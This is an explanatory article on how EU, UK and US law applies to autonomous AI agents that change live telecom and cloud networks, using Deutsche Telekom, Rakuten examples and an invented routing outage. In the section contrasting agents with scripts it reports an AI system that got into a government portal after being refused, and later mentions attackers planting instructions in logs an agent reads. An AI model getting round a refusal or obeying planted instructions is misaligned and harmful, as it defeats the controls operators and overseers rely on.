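# Regulating autonomous AI agents that operate critical digital infrastructure

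## How an AI agent operates a network, and which rules already cover the operator

Telecom, cloud, data-centre and internet-naming companies have begun to let AI agents run parts of their live systems. An AI agent here is a system built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans a series of steps, uses software tools and acts on the results with little or no human approval. It might work out why a group of mobile masts is overloaded, or move traffic off a failing link. If it makes a mistake, people can lose their phone service or the cloud service their bank runs on.

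Companies that run critical digital infrastructure must already comply with laws on resilience, incident reporting, supply-chain security and artificial intelligence. None of the main laws mentions AI agents. The question for regulators is how these laws apply when an AI agent decides to change a live network and no engineer reviews the change first.

For now, AI agents in telecom networks more often recommend actions than carry them out unsupervised. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes an industry in which agents analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, and unsupervised execution is a longer-term ambition. But some agents already act on their own, and at least one large European operator has published figures on what its agent did.

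### The infrastructure and the companies around it

Critical digital infrastructure means the networks and services that other services rely on. NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555), the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, provides a usable list: internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another; the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses; the registries behind endings such as .de; cloud computing and data centres; content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to users; trust services, which issue things like electronic signatures; and public telecom networks and services. One company can fall into several of these categories. For example, large telecom groups often sell cloud services as well.

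Three kinds of company are involved in running an agent. The operator runs the infrastructure and deploys the agent on it. The agent vendor builds the agent, or the network-management product that contains it. The model provider trains the underlying language model and usually hosts it, so the agent sends a request to the provider's servers each time it needs to decide something. An operator that writes its own agent is also the agent vendor.

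The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) uses different terms for these roles and does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets the omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. An agent still meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. When an agent is built on a third party's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system built on it. The model provider has duties for the model, while the system's provider (here the agent vendor) and its "deployer" (here the operator) have separate sets of duties for the system.

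Nannini and colleagues also list what sets agents apart from other AI systems: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, change things outside themselves, and adjust the plan based on the results. The ability to change things outside themselves matters most for a network. If an agent with the right permissions misdiagnoses a fault, it may reconfigure a router based on that mistake, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong paragraph.

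### One repair, from alarm to rollback

Suppose a link between two data centres starts losing packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The monitoring system raises an alarm, which the agent receives as text, along with the operator's standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call.

The agent first collects evidence. It calls one tool to fetch the router's logs and another to fetch the past hour's traffic counters, and it may also fetch a list of recent configuration changes. Each result goes back into the language model as text and shapes the next request. If the logs show errors on one port, for example, the agent can ask for that port's optical readings. None of these steps changes the network. *6G* (Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, 2026), an article by engineers at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, proposes a catalogue of agent tools that separates those that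 read from those that write. An operator can then let an agent read data without letting it make changes.

Suppose the model then diagnoses a failing optical part at one end of the link. The agent proposes raising the link's "cost" in the routing settings. Routers prefer the path with the lowest total cost, so traffic will move to another path while a technician replaces the part. The whole change may be a few lines of configuration, but a small mistake could cause a larger problem. The other path may lack the capacity for the extra traffic, or the agent may have set the new cost on the wrong router.

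If the operator has set up an approval gate, the agent's proposal goes to an engineer and enters change management, the procedure by which a company assesses, tests, approves and records changes to a live system. Without a gate, the agent sends the change straight to the network. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, Tomás (2026) reported in October, in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, that the company is extending its agents across the network while keeping human approval for critical changes.

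An AI agent can act on a network through interfaces that operators built for earlier kinds of automation. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes these interfaces in each domain. In the transport network, which carries traffic between sites, a central controller holds a map of the whole topology and accepts routing instructions from outside software. The radio network has a programmable controller with one part for control loops faster than a second and another for slower, policy-level decisions. In cloud systems, an agent can specify the state it wants, and orchestration software such as Kubernetes makes the running system match, even if the agent specified the wrong state.

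After the change, the agent has to verify it by reading the counters again and checking whether packet loss has fallen. A careful operator would want it to check more than that, because a change can clear the original alarm but break something two networks away.

If the result is bad, the remedy is rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. Rakuten Mobile uses rollback in a system that saves energy by switching off parts of its radio network. According to Soldani and colleagues, the system collects data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand, makes a decision for each cell and carries it out automatically. When service measurements worsen, it reverts the change. After repeated failures, it opens a ticket for staff and stops acting on the affected equipment. The forecasts come from conventional machine learning, so the system is little evidence of how well a language model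 would choose, but the same rollback design would work for an agent.

Soldani and colleagues point out that switching off an agent does not restore a network whose state is spread over many machines, so the operator needs a separate recovery procedure in case rollback fails. A routing error can be hard to reverse because it may cut the path the correction would have to travel.

At Rakuten Mobile, a set of agents runs this loop in second-line support for the live radio network. The agents gather evidence, pick a recovery action and verify the outcome before closing the case. A person can afterwards confirm or correct the recorded cause. Another agent investigates faults in the system that handles voice calls, but it only reads and reports. Soldani and colleagues give no case counts, success rates or response times for either, so their account does not establish how often the agents are right.

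### What separates an agent from a script

Network automation is decades old, and most of it consists of scripts. A script for the failing link might raise the link's routing metric to a set value and open a ticket if packet loss exceeds 1% for five minutes. The same input always gives the same output. An engineer can read and test each branch before the script goes live, and can find the line that caused an accident afterward. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), from the trade association of telecom operators and their suppliers, likewise distinguishes automation, which relies on predefined rules, from autonomous networks, in which the system makes its own decisions.

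Engineers write an agent's goal, tools and limits, and the model chooses the steps as it runs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually picks at random among the likely ones, so the same alarm can lead to different diagnoses on different days. Operators can remove most of this randomness, but they cannot easily prevent small differences in the input, such as a log message reworded by a software update, from changing the result. A provider that hosts the model may also replace it with a newer version, which the operator's earlier tests did not cover.

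AI agents are attractive for network repair because engineers don't have to foresee every fault. Ameur and colleagues divide automated repair into detection, root-cause analysis and resolution. They attribute the recent interest in language models to the resolution step, because choosing a remedy takes planning that fixed rules handle badly. Soldani and colleagues are more guarded and see a place for agents where engineers cannot list all the possible faults in advance, as when a problem spans several parts of the network. They would leave routine actions to deterministic controls because agents can fail and be attacked in new ways.

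An agent that meets a refusal may look for another way in, whereas a script stops or fails in a way its writer could have predicted. Pearce mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal had turned down its first request. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weak defence against this, since the model may misread it or give it too little weight. A limit built into the agent's tools is firmer. If the software that pushes routing changes rejects any change touching more than one router, it will do so whatever the model produces. Nannini and colleagues make a related point about security, listing the enforcement of minimal privileges outside the generative model among the compliance problems particular to agents.

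### Autonomy levels 0 to 5

Telecom companies describe how far they have automated their networks using a scale that the TM Forum first published in *Autonomous Networks* (2019) and has since reworded. The 2019 version divides network operation into five tasks and assigns each to people, systems or both. The tasks are execution, awareness (noticing what is happening), analysis, decision and intent (setting the goal). The table below pairs that division with the TM Forum's 2024 descriptions.

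| Level | What the system does (2024) | What people still do (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Assists with monitoring | All five tasks |
| 1, assisted | Runs a repetitive, preconfigured sub-task | Share execution; do the rest |
| 2, partial autonomy | Runs a closed loop for specific units under fixed rules | Share awareness; analyse, decide and set goals |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in some domains, under programmable policies | Share analysis and decision; set goals |
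| 4, high autonomy | Decides across domains, using prediction and continuous learning | Share goal-setting |
| 5, full autonomy | Runs all services and domains over their whole life cycle | None of the five |

The large step is from Level 3 to Level 4. According to the TM Forum, machines at Level 3 help people make decisions but still depend on human oversight. At Level 4, the network manages itself and handles complex tasks, but a person still sets the objective and the system works out how to meet it. Telecoms Tech News says the most common misreading of the scale is that Level 4 leaves no people in the control room.

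Each rating applies to one scenario, meaning one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. A company that advertises Level 4 may therefore have reached it for a single task. Rakuten Mobile's score of 4.0 in February 2026, for example, was for its energy-saving system. Soldani and colleagues note that the assessment left out one of the energy-saving functions and that the public register marks the scenario as partial. They also note that the TM Forum validates the method and the evidence for a rating but does not measure how the network performs.

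A high level also doesn't imply a language model. Rakuten's system reached Level 4 using forecasts, and an agent that only writes recommendations for engineers would rank lower, however sophisticated its model. The definitions have also changed. Level 2 involved an AI model in 2019 but involves statically configured rules in the 2024 text. None of the laws discussed below uses the scale, so a regulator who is told that a system is at Level 4 still has to ask which changes it can make on its own.

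### An agent at work: RAN Guardian

Deutsche Telekom announced in *AI agents for mobile network*, dated 13 November 2025, that its RAN Guardian Agent was live in Germany. RAN stands for radio access network, the masts and equipment that connect phones. In its first month, the agent autonomously triggered more than 100 remediation actions at Christmas markets, according to Geelen in the company's early 2026 press release, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*.

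RAN Guardian consists of several agents that work in sequence. One searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events and estimates their location and attendance. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors them in real time and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for instance by reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and records what it did. Geelen explains that Deutsche Telekom built the system with Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Deutsche Telekom is therefore both the operator and, in large part, the agent vendor, while Google is the model provider.

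The company says the agent has cut the time needed to manage a major event from hours to around a minute. All of these figures are the company's own, and they do not include how many of the 100 actions were mistaken or had to be undone. During the February 2026 carnival season, the agent dealt with about 130 events served by 611 mobile sites. Only five of those sites reached peak load and needed adjusting, so most of the work was checking. Neither release gives a TM Forum level for the agent.

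An error in such a system would mostly affect people near a particular mast. Errors in the next system, MINDR, could reach further because it applies the same approach to the radio, transport and core networks together. Routing decisions take effect in the transport network, and a bad one can cut off everyone connected through it. Deutsche Telekom is developing MINDR with Google Cloud, and Geelen said its first production releases would come later in 2026.

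### A faulty change at 02:10

An invented case shows how the law divides up such an accident. An operator has 2 million cloud users in the EU and also runs a mobile network. Its AI agent runs on a model rented from a separate company. At 02:10, the agent makes a faulty routing change without an engineer's approval. The change cuts off 140,000 cloud users and stops voice calls for 20,000 mobile users. Both outages last 75 minutes.

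Outage rules tend to count affected users, minutes, or the two multiplied together (user-minutes). The cloud outage affects 7% of the operator's cloud users and comes to 10.5 million user-minutes, compared with 1.5 million for the voice outage.

The agent used permissions that the operator had given it, and the routers accepted the change because it was correctly written. No attacker or broken equipment was involved. Soldani and colleagues warn that low-level monitoring alone cannot establish whether a well-formed network action makes sense. The operator would probably learn of the fault from its effects, and the explanation would be in logs held partly by the operator and perhaps partly by the company that hosts the model.

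### The main laws

Nannini and colleagues map eight EU instruments that can apply to an agent alongside the AI Act, and find that which ones apply depends largely on what the agent does and in which field. Fewer apply to an agent that makes changes to networks. The table gives the main EU laws and their nearest British and American counterparts as of early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it demands | Does it apply today? |
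|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Operator | Manage cybersecurity risk, including risk from suppliers, and report significant incidents | Yes, since October 2024, through national laws that some countries passed late |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | Operators that a government designates as critical | Prepare for hazards such as natural disasters and sabotage | Yes, but its main duties exempt digital infrastructure |
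| DORA (EU) | Financial firms, and technology suppliers that EU authorities designate as critical | Control technology risk, including through contracts with suppliers | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software products, which can include the agent vendor | Design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities | In part: reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
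| AI Act (EU) | Agent vendor, operator and model provider, each with different duties | Document general-purpose models; test, log and oversee high-risk AI systems | In part: model duties since August 2025; the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 |
| Telecom security regime (UK) | Operators of public telecom networks and services | Reduce the risk of security compromises, prepare for them and report serious ones | Yes, since October 2022 |
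| Federal Communications Commission outage rules (US) | Communications providers | Report large outages | Yes |

Most of the legal duties fall on the operator. Only the AI Act regulates model providers as such. The other laws apply to a model provider only if it has another role, such as selling cloud computing, or indirectly, through the contracts its customers must negotiate. An agent vendor that supplies software as a product comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, while one that runs the agent for the operator as a managed service may fall under NIS2 in its own right.

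The rules that apply to the invented operator also depend on the country. In the EU, NIS2 covers both its cloud service and its mobile network. In Britain, the telecom security regime would cover the mobile network, and the separate Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 would cover the cloud service. The American outage rules would cover the 20,000 people who could not make calls, but not the 140,000 who lost their cloud service. Whether DORA applied would depend on the operator's customers. If some of the cloud users were banks, they would have duties of their own that night and contract terms to hold the operator to.

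## Resilience law, and why the EU AI Act leaves most network agents out

The operator's broadest duty in the invented case comes from Article 21 of NIS2. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems an operator uses, and to prevent or limit the harm that incidents do to customers and other services. The duty applies whatever technology created the risk, so it covers AI agents even though the articles that bind operators do not mention them. The directive's recitals mention artificial intelligence as a tool for improving security.

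They do so through two definitions. A "network and information system" includes any device that processes digital data automatically under a program, so it covers both the routers and the servers on which the agent runs. An "incident" is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The change at 02:10 counts as one because it made a cloud service and a voice service unavailable for 75 minutes. An incident doesn't require an attacker, since Article 21 takes an all-hazards approach and the recitals put system failures and human error alongside malicious acts.

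Article 21 lists ten areas that every operator's measures must cover. Several are directly relevant to an agent: risk analysis, incident handling, business continuity, the security of suppliers, the acquisition and maintenance of systems, and access control.

An outage is not in itself a breach. The operator has to take proportionate measures, given its size, its exposure, the cost of the measures, and how likely and how severe an incident would be. A supervisor investigating the 02:10 change would therefore mostly examine decisions made months earlier, including whether the operator considered that the agent might misdiagnose a fault, how many routers it let the agent change at once, and whether staff could undo a change quickly. An operator with 2 million cloud users would struggle to show that letting an agent write to every router without limits was proportionate. It would have a much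 stronger case if it had capped the agent at a single link and rehearsed the recovery, even if the outage had been just as long. However, the article doesn't specify how often an agent may be wrong, and it is hard to plan for what will count as "appropriate" when few operators have run such agents for long.

### Detailed rules for the cloud service, but not for the mobile network

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which the Commission adopted in October 2024, specifies what Article 21 requires of some operators. Its annex sets out technical requirements in 13 parts. The regulation applies to top-level domain registries, a few kinds of online platform, and providers of domain name services, cloud services, data centres, content delivery networks and trust services. It also applies to managed service providers, which could include an agent vendor that runs the agent on the operator's behalf.

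The annex was plainly written with human administrators in mind, but most of it carries over to an agent without much strain.

| Subject | What the operator must do | What follows for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify risks, including single points of failure, and review them at least yearly and after significant changes to operations | Handing live routing to an agent is probably such a change, so the operator should not wait for the yearly review |
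| Access rights | Grant only the access each user or system needs, separate duties and keep a register | The register should show what the agent can change and who authorised it |
| Administration accounts | Reserve special accounts for administration and restrict their privileges as far as possible | The agent needs an account limited to the equipment it is there to manage |
| Logging | Record, where appropriate, what administration accounts do and any changes to critical configuration files | The log should contain the 02:10 change, but it may not explain why the model chose it |
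| Review after an incident | Find the root cause where possible and write down the lessons | "A wrong routing command" is an easy finding, and the reason for the command is a harder one |

The annex's rule on user identities fits agents less well. Operators must link each user's identity to a single person, and may allow shared identities only where they are necessary and approved. If an agent logs in with an engineer's credentials, the records will show that the engineer made the change. The simplest way to comply is to give the agent its own system identity, since the access rules cover systems as well as people. The annex's change management rules also cover configuration changes, including emergency ones.

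The regulation leaves out telecom networks, telecom services and internet exchange points. In the invented case, the cloud service must meet the detailed annex, while the mobile network is subject only to Article 21 itself and whatever its own country has added. It is odd that a single change by a single agent falls under two sets of requirements. An operator could apply the annex to both services, and many groups that sell cloud and mobile services from shared equipment may find that easier than treating them separately. But a telecom regulator could not cite the annex against the mobile network.

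### Britain's two-person rule

In Britain the mobile network would come under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which rewrote the security duties in the Communications Act 2003. Providers of public networks and services must take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risks of "security compromises" and to prepare for them. The definition includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network or service, so it covers a faulty change by the operator's own agent as well as hacking.

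So far this is close to NIS2, but the Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 are more specific than anything in the EU annex about who may change a network. They deal with "security critical functions", which are those likely to have a material effect on the proper operation of the whole network or a material part of it. Before anyone makes a significant or manual change to such a function, one authorised person must propose it and another responsible person must approve it. Under the same regulation, providers must automate changes to these functions where possible.

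The two instructions made sense for scripts. Engineers typing commands into routers at night are a known source of outages, so the rule requires a second person's review or, preferably, a tested script. An AI agent doesn't fit this arrangement well because it is automated but also decides what to do. If the 02:10 change was "significant", the operator has a problem, because a software agent is not a person in law, so no authorised person proposed the change, and nobody approved it. If it was a routine automated adjustment, the operator did what the regulations encourage. Changing one link's routing metric looks routine beforehand, but the loss of voice service for 20,000 people makes it look significant afterwards. To comply, an operator would have to sort an agent's possible changes into significant and routine in advance, and require human approval for the significant ones.

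The 2022 regulations also require a network provider to be able to identify the risks of security compromises without relying on people, equipment or stored data outside the UK, and to be able to run the network without them if necessary. The EU annex has no equivalent requirement. An agent that sends every decision to a model hosted abroad can still comply with the UK rule, but the provider must be able to operate without that model.

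In December 2022 the government issued a code of practice that gives guidance on how to comply, with more demanding timetables for the largest providers. Departing from the code is not automatically an offence, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes the code into account and can ask a provider to explain any departure. The code came out within days of ChatGPT's release, so its guidance on automation was written when automation was done with scripts.

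The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 to data centres and managed service providers, among others. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as progressing through Parliament. Once the Bill becomes law, most of it will still need secondary legislation before it takes effect, and Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, does not expect it to have substantive effect until around 2028.

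Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled an amendment to the Bill on 19 October, intended to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation are to follow. If the term "incident" ends up covering only attacks, the faulty change at 02:10 will not count. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Lords' National Resilience Committee had already found the Bill short of the necessary security standards and urged ministers to widen the scope of regulation. The committee was concerned about hostile states, but a wider scope would presumably cover more accidents too.

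### Montana's law on infrastructure controlled by AI

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 21, but one state, Montana, has legislated on almost exactly this subject. Its Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, mainly limits the state's power to restrict the private use of computing. It also requires deployers to have a reasonable risk management policy for critical infrastructure facilities that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

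This duty is light, since the Act sets no test that the AI system has to pass. How it applies to telecoms is also uncertain, because it covers "facilities", a word that fits a switching centre or a mast more easily than a routing setting, and the 02:10 change was made entirely in software. The Montana policy would add little for an operator that already complies with NIS2 or the British regulations.

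### The AI Act's test for a high-risk agent

All of these laws regulate the company that runs the network. The AI Act would also regulate the agent itself, but only if the agent is a high-risk AI system. Before selling such an agent, the vendor would have to set up a risk management process, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The operator would have to keep the agent's logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

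Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems used as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities such as water and electricity. The European Commission proposed an interpretation of this wording in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the resulting test a "narrow gateway" and identifies three conditions, all of which an agent must meet to fall under point 2.

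The first condition is that the AI system is a safety component. For infrastructure, the European Commission takes this to mean a system that directly protects physical integrity by reducing or controlling risks of physical harm to people or damage to property. It lists six qualifying functions, including detecting dangerous situations, spotting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, triggering a safe stop, and supervising another safety system. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify.

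The second condition concerns the sector, and it is easy to meet. The Commission's list of critical digital infrastructure has the same categories as the one in NIS2.

The third condition is that a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until July 2026 to do this. The directive exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties, so for a telecom or cloud company the designation may matter more under the AI Act than under the directive itself. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same AI system is not classed as high-risk when a company without the designation uses it.

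This third condition is the Commission's interpretation. It is debatable because the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, which defines it as an asset, network or system necessary for an essential service, whoever owns it. The condition is also awkward for vendors, who must classify a product before they sell it and may not know which customers have been designated. The Commission answers that a designated operator can require a compliant system in its purchasing documents without revealing why.

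The draft's one example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk are much closer to what network agents do. They include systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise the network, adapt it to customers' needs, predict its load and help staff with the technical manual for network maintenance.

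Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian predicts load at events and reallocates capacity, and Rakuten Mobile's system optimises energy use, so both would be outside the high-risk category. Under the draft, the repair agent that caused the 02:10 outage in the invented case is almost certainly not high-risk either, though it is a slightly closer call. The Commission's illustrations of a safety function include detecting "abnormal behaviour" in infrastructure and adjusting how the infrastructure works in response, which describes a repair agent rather well. But the functions they illustrate all concern preventing physical harm, and dropped packets are not physical harm.

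### Autonomy makes little difference to the test

Under the draft, an agent that acts without approval does not face stricter rules than one that only advises. The European Commission writes that the intended purpose alone decides whether a system falls under Annex III, and that human involvement has no effect. A vendor therefore cannot escape the category by adding an approval button, and an operator can remove the approval gate from a routing agent without bringing it into the category.

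Autonomy still matters in some of the examples. A system that warns a power grid's control room of coming outages is excluded, partly because it "does not act on itself" and leaves the decision to staff. A traffic analysis tool is excluded partly because it does not directly trigger changes, whereas a system that adjusts traffic lights is included. A network agent that makes changes can't be excluded on the same grounds as these advisory tools, so its exclusion has to rest on its lack of a physical safety role.

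Under paragraph 75 of the draft, vendors cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. Linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one high-risk system, and the Commission explicitly extends this to "agentic AI systems" that coordinate through linked actions. Suppose a data-centre vendor sells three cooperating agents, one that tunes the cooling, one that schedules maintenance and one that can silence or trigger the fire alarm. If they work together on fire safety, the vendor would have to treat the whole set as high-risk. The paragraph does not make a group of agents high-risk if their shared purpose is repairing routes, because combining components that have no safety purpose does not create one.

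Vendors of general-purpose agents are more likely to fall under the high-risk rules. If a vendor presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of operations and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes those uses. An operator may also take on the vendor's obligations if it changes an agent's intended purpose, for example by connecting an agent sold for network optimisation to the fire controls.

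Recital 55 of the Act excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category, however important they are. The draft gives the example of a decoy system that finds and neutralises attacks in real time. An agent that only blocks malicious traffic would also be excluded. An agent that also repairs faults would not be used "solely" for cybersecurity, but it would count as high-risk only if it had a direct safety role.

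AI that is part of a regulated product can also be classed as high-risk, and the listed products include radio equipment, such as base stations. But the AI system must again be a safety component, or be the regulated product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission adds that safety in this sense can exclude risks to the radio spectrum and electromagnetic compatibility. Few network agents are likely to qualify as high-risk under these rules.

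### Does a failed emergency call count as a danger to health?

Some engineering papers on network automation call these agents high-risk because telecom networks are critical infrastructure. This addresses only the second condition, and the papers don't apply the safety-component test. Their conclusion may still be defensible for some agents, because the Commission has arguably read that test too narrowly.

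The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers health and safety. In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission accepts that meeting either condition is enough. Its example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system qualifies if a malfunction could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. In its chapter on infrastructure, however, the Commission omits the second condition and would classify a system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of the six safety functions.

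The second route arguably covers an agent that controls how voice calls travel, even though its purpose is to keep calls flowing efficiently. In the invented case, its failure leaves 20,000 people unable to make a call for 75 minutes, and some of them may need an ambulance. The draft's high-risk road systems include a traffic controller whose key advantage is better traffic flow, and one of the dangers the Commission cites is that a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It is hard to see why a failure that stops people from calling an ambulance should be treated differently.

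Annex III and the rule for regulated products both use the words "intended to be used" as a safety component, and the Commission applies the product rule to the gas optimiser even though it has no protective purpose. This weakens a possible defence of the draft, that these words in Annex III exclude a system without a protective purpose even if its failure would be dangerous.

Recital 55 gives some support to both sides. It bases the category on the risk that failures endanger life and health on a large scale and appreciably disrupt social and economic activities. The two harms are joined by "and", so economic disruption alone was probably never meant to be sufficient, though a narrow focus on fire and collapsing structures seems to leave disruption out. The loss of cloud service for 140,000 people would not make the agent high-risk on either reading, unless the service was something like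 a hospital's record system. The Commission also does not count purely financial loss or minor service degradation as endangerment.

The recital also describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure "or the health and safety of persons and property". The draft treats these alternatives as a single requirement. But the recital also says that safety components are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. This favours the narrow reading, since an agent that runs the routing is more like a working part of the network than an extra safeguard. The Commission applies this point inconsistently. It notes that a bridge can be managed without the AI system that recognises heavy loads, and treats this as a sign that the system is a safety component. It also notes that traffic can be managed without a flow-analysis tool, but treats this as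 a reason to exclude the tool.

A failed call also endangers people less directly than a wrong traffic light, which can cause a crash within seconds. The failed call does harm only if somebody needs help at that moment and has no other way to get it, and a phone that loses its own network can often reach the emergency number through a competitor's. Under the draft, vendors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so the availability of another network would weigh against classification.

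The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, changed the definition itself in July. It states that a safety function exists only where the intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Its recitals add that systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have one. That confirms much of the Commission's approach. But the legislators kept the other route, under which a component qualifies because its failure endangers people. The draft had appeared two months earlier, so they could have removed that route for infrastructure.

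Going by the wording, the broader reading is the stronger one for an agent whose failure would cut off emergency calls. It is much weaker for agents that save energy or add capacity at a Christmas market, which are the kinds operators have mostly described so far. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. No final version appears to have been adopted by early December 2026, though Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expected one by the end of the year.

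### The case for leaving agents out, and the case for doing more

The Commission's main reason for a narrow category is proportionality. Annex III is meant to cover a limited set of uses and spare most AI systems the cost of compliance. If every tool that could contribute to an outage counted as a safety component, nearly all network software that uses some machine learning would be high-risk, including the load-forecasting tools that operators have used for years. The European Parliament and Council likewise wrote that the old definition could extend the category beyond what the risks justified.

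The other reason is that cybersecurity law already covers these risks. NIS2 applies to the operator whether or not the agent is high-risk, it covers availability as well as attacks, and its requirements scale with the severity of what could go wrong. A second set of duties for the same outage might add paperwork without improving safety much.

This is persuasive about the operator, but it doesn't address the vendor. Article 21 obliges the operator to manage the risk of using an agent, but doesn't oblige the company that built the agent to document its error rate, design it so that staff can oversee it, or test it for the purpose it was sold for. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure products, but a secure agent can still choose the wrong router. Under the narrow reading, an operator that wants this information has to obtain it by contract. A large telecom group can probably manage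 that, but a regional data-centre company may not have the bargaining power.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, makes a broader case for resilience standards. It argues that AI is becoming part of the core operation of American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and then spent decades struggling with the resulting security problems. AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because models need data centres, power and telecom links, and a failure in either could spread to the other. As AI replaces staff, fewer people remain who could step in or reverse a decision.

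The paper's examples of serious harm are a power cut and dry water pipes, and its setting is the United States, where an operator may have no general duty like Article 21. Its argument also rests more on analogy than on measurement, and does not establish that a European telecom operator under NIS2 needs a second law. But its point about staff also applies to Europe. An approval gate or a manual recovery plan works only if engineers are available to use it at 02:10, and neither the AI Act test nor the TM Forum's levels measures whether an operator still has those engineers.

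Pendleton and colleagues put most weight on timing, and want standards in place before AI is so deeply embedded that fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive. But Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. McCann FitzGerald note that systems already in use before the new date stay outside those duties unless their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. So even if the final guidelines or a court took the broader view, an agent that a private operator installs before December 2027 could keep running without meeting those duties. The operator, the vendor and the model provider might disagree about whether replacing the agent's language model with a newer one counts as a significant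 design change.

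## When an outage caused by an agent must be reported

After restoring service at 03:25, the operator in the invented case has to work out whom to tell and how soon. In the EU, Article 23 of the NIS2 Directive sets the main reporting deadlines (EUR-Lex, 2022). It covers every "significant" incident whatever the cause, so an operator must report a significant outage even if its own software was at fault.

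The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. A final report with the likely root cause is due within one month of submitting that notification. The reports go to the national computer security incident response team or, in some cases, to the supervising authority.

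The reporting deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of a significant incident, not from 02:10. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) treats an operator as aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that such an incident has occurred. If staff reach that point at 04:00 on a Monday, the early warning is due by 04:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 04:00 on Thursday. They may reach it late if the agent records its own repair as successful and raises no alarm. But once a customer or journalist has told the operator about a possible incident, the operator must assess it promptly.

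The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the operator suspects a malicious act. This can be hard to judge within a day when an agent caused the outage. The operator may know that the agent sent the bad command but not whether an attacker had planted an instruction in a log message or ticket that the agent read. The operator can correct its first guess in the 72-hour notification, and Article 23 provides that notifying does not in itself increase the operator's liability.

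### Thresholds for cloud and other digital services

NIS2 defines a significant incident as one that has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to other people. The implementing regulation sets numerical thresholds for cloud services and most other digital infrastructure.

| Service | Complete outage | Partial outage |
|---|---|---|
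| Cloud, content delivery and managed services | More than 30 minutes | More than 5% of the service's EU users, or more than 1 million if that is fewer, for over an hour |
| Domain name resolution | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for over an hour |
| Resolution by a top-level domain registry | Any duration | Average response time above 10 seconds for over an hour |
| Data centre | Any duration | Any limit on availability for over an hour |

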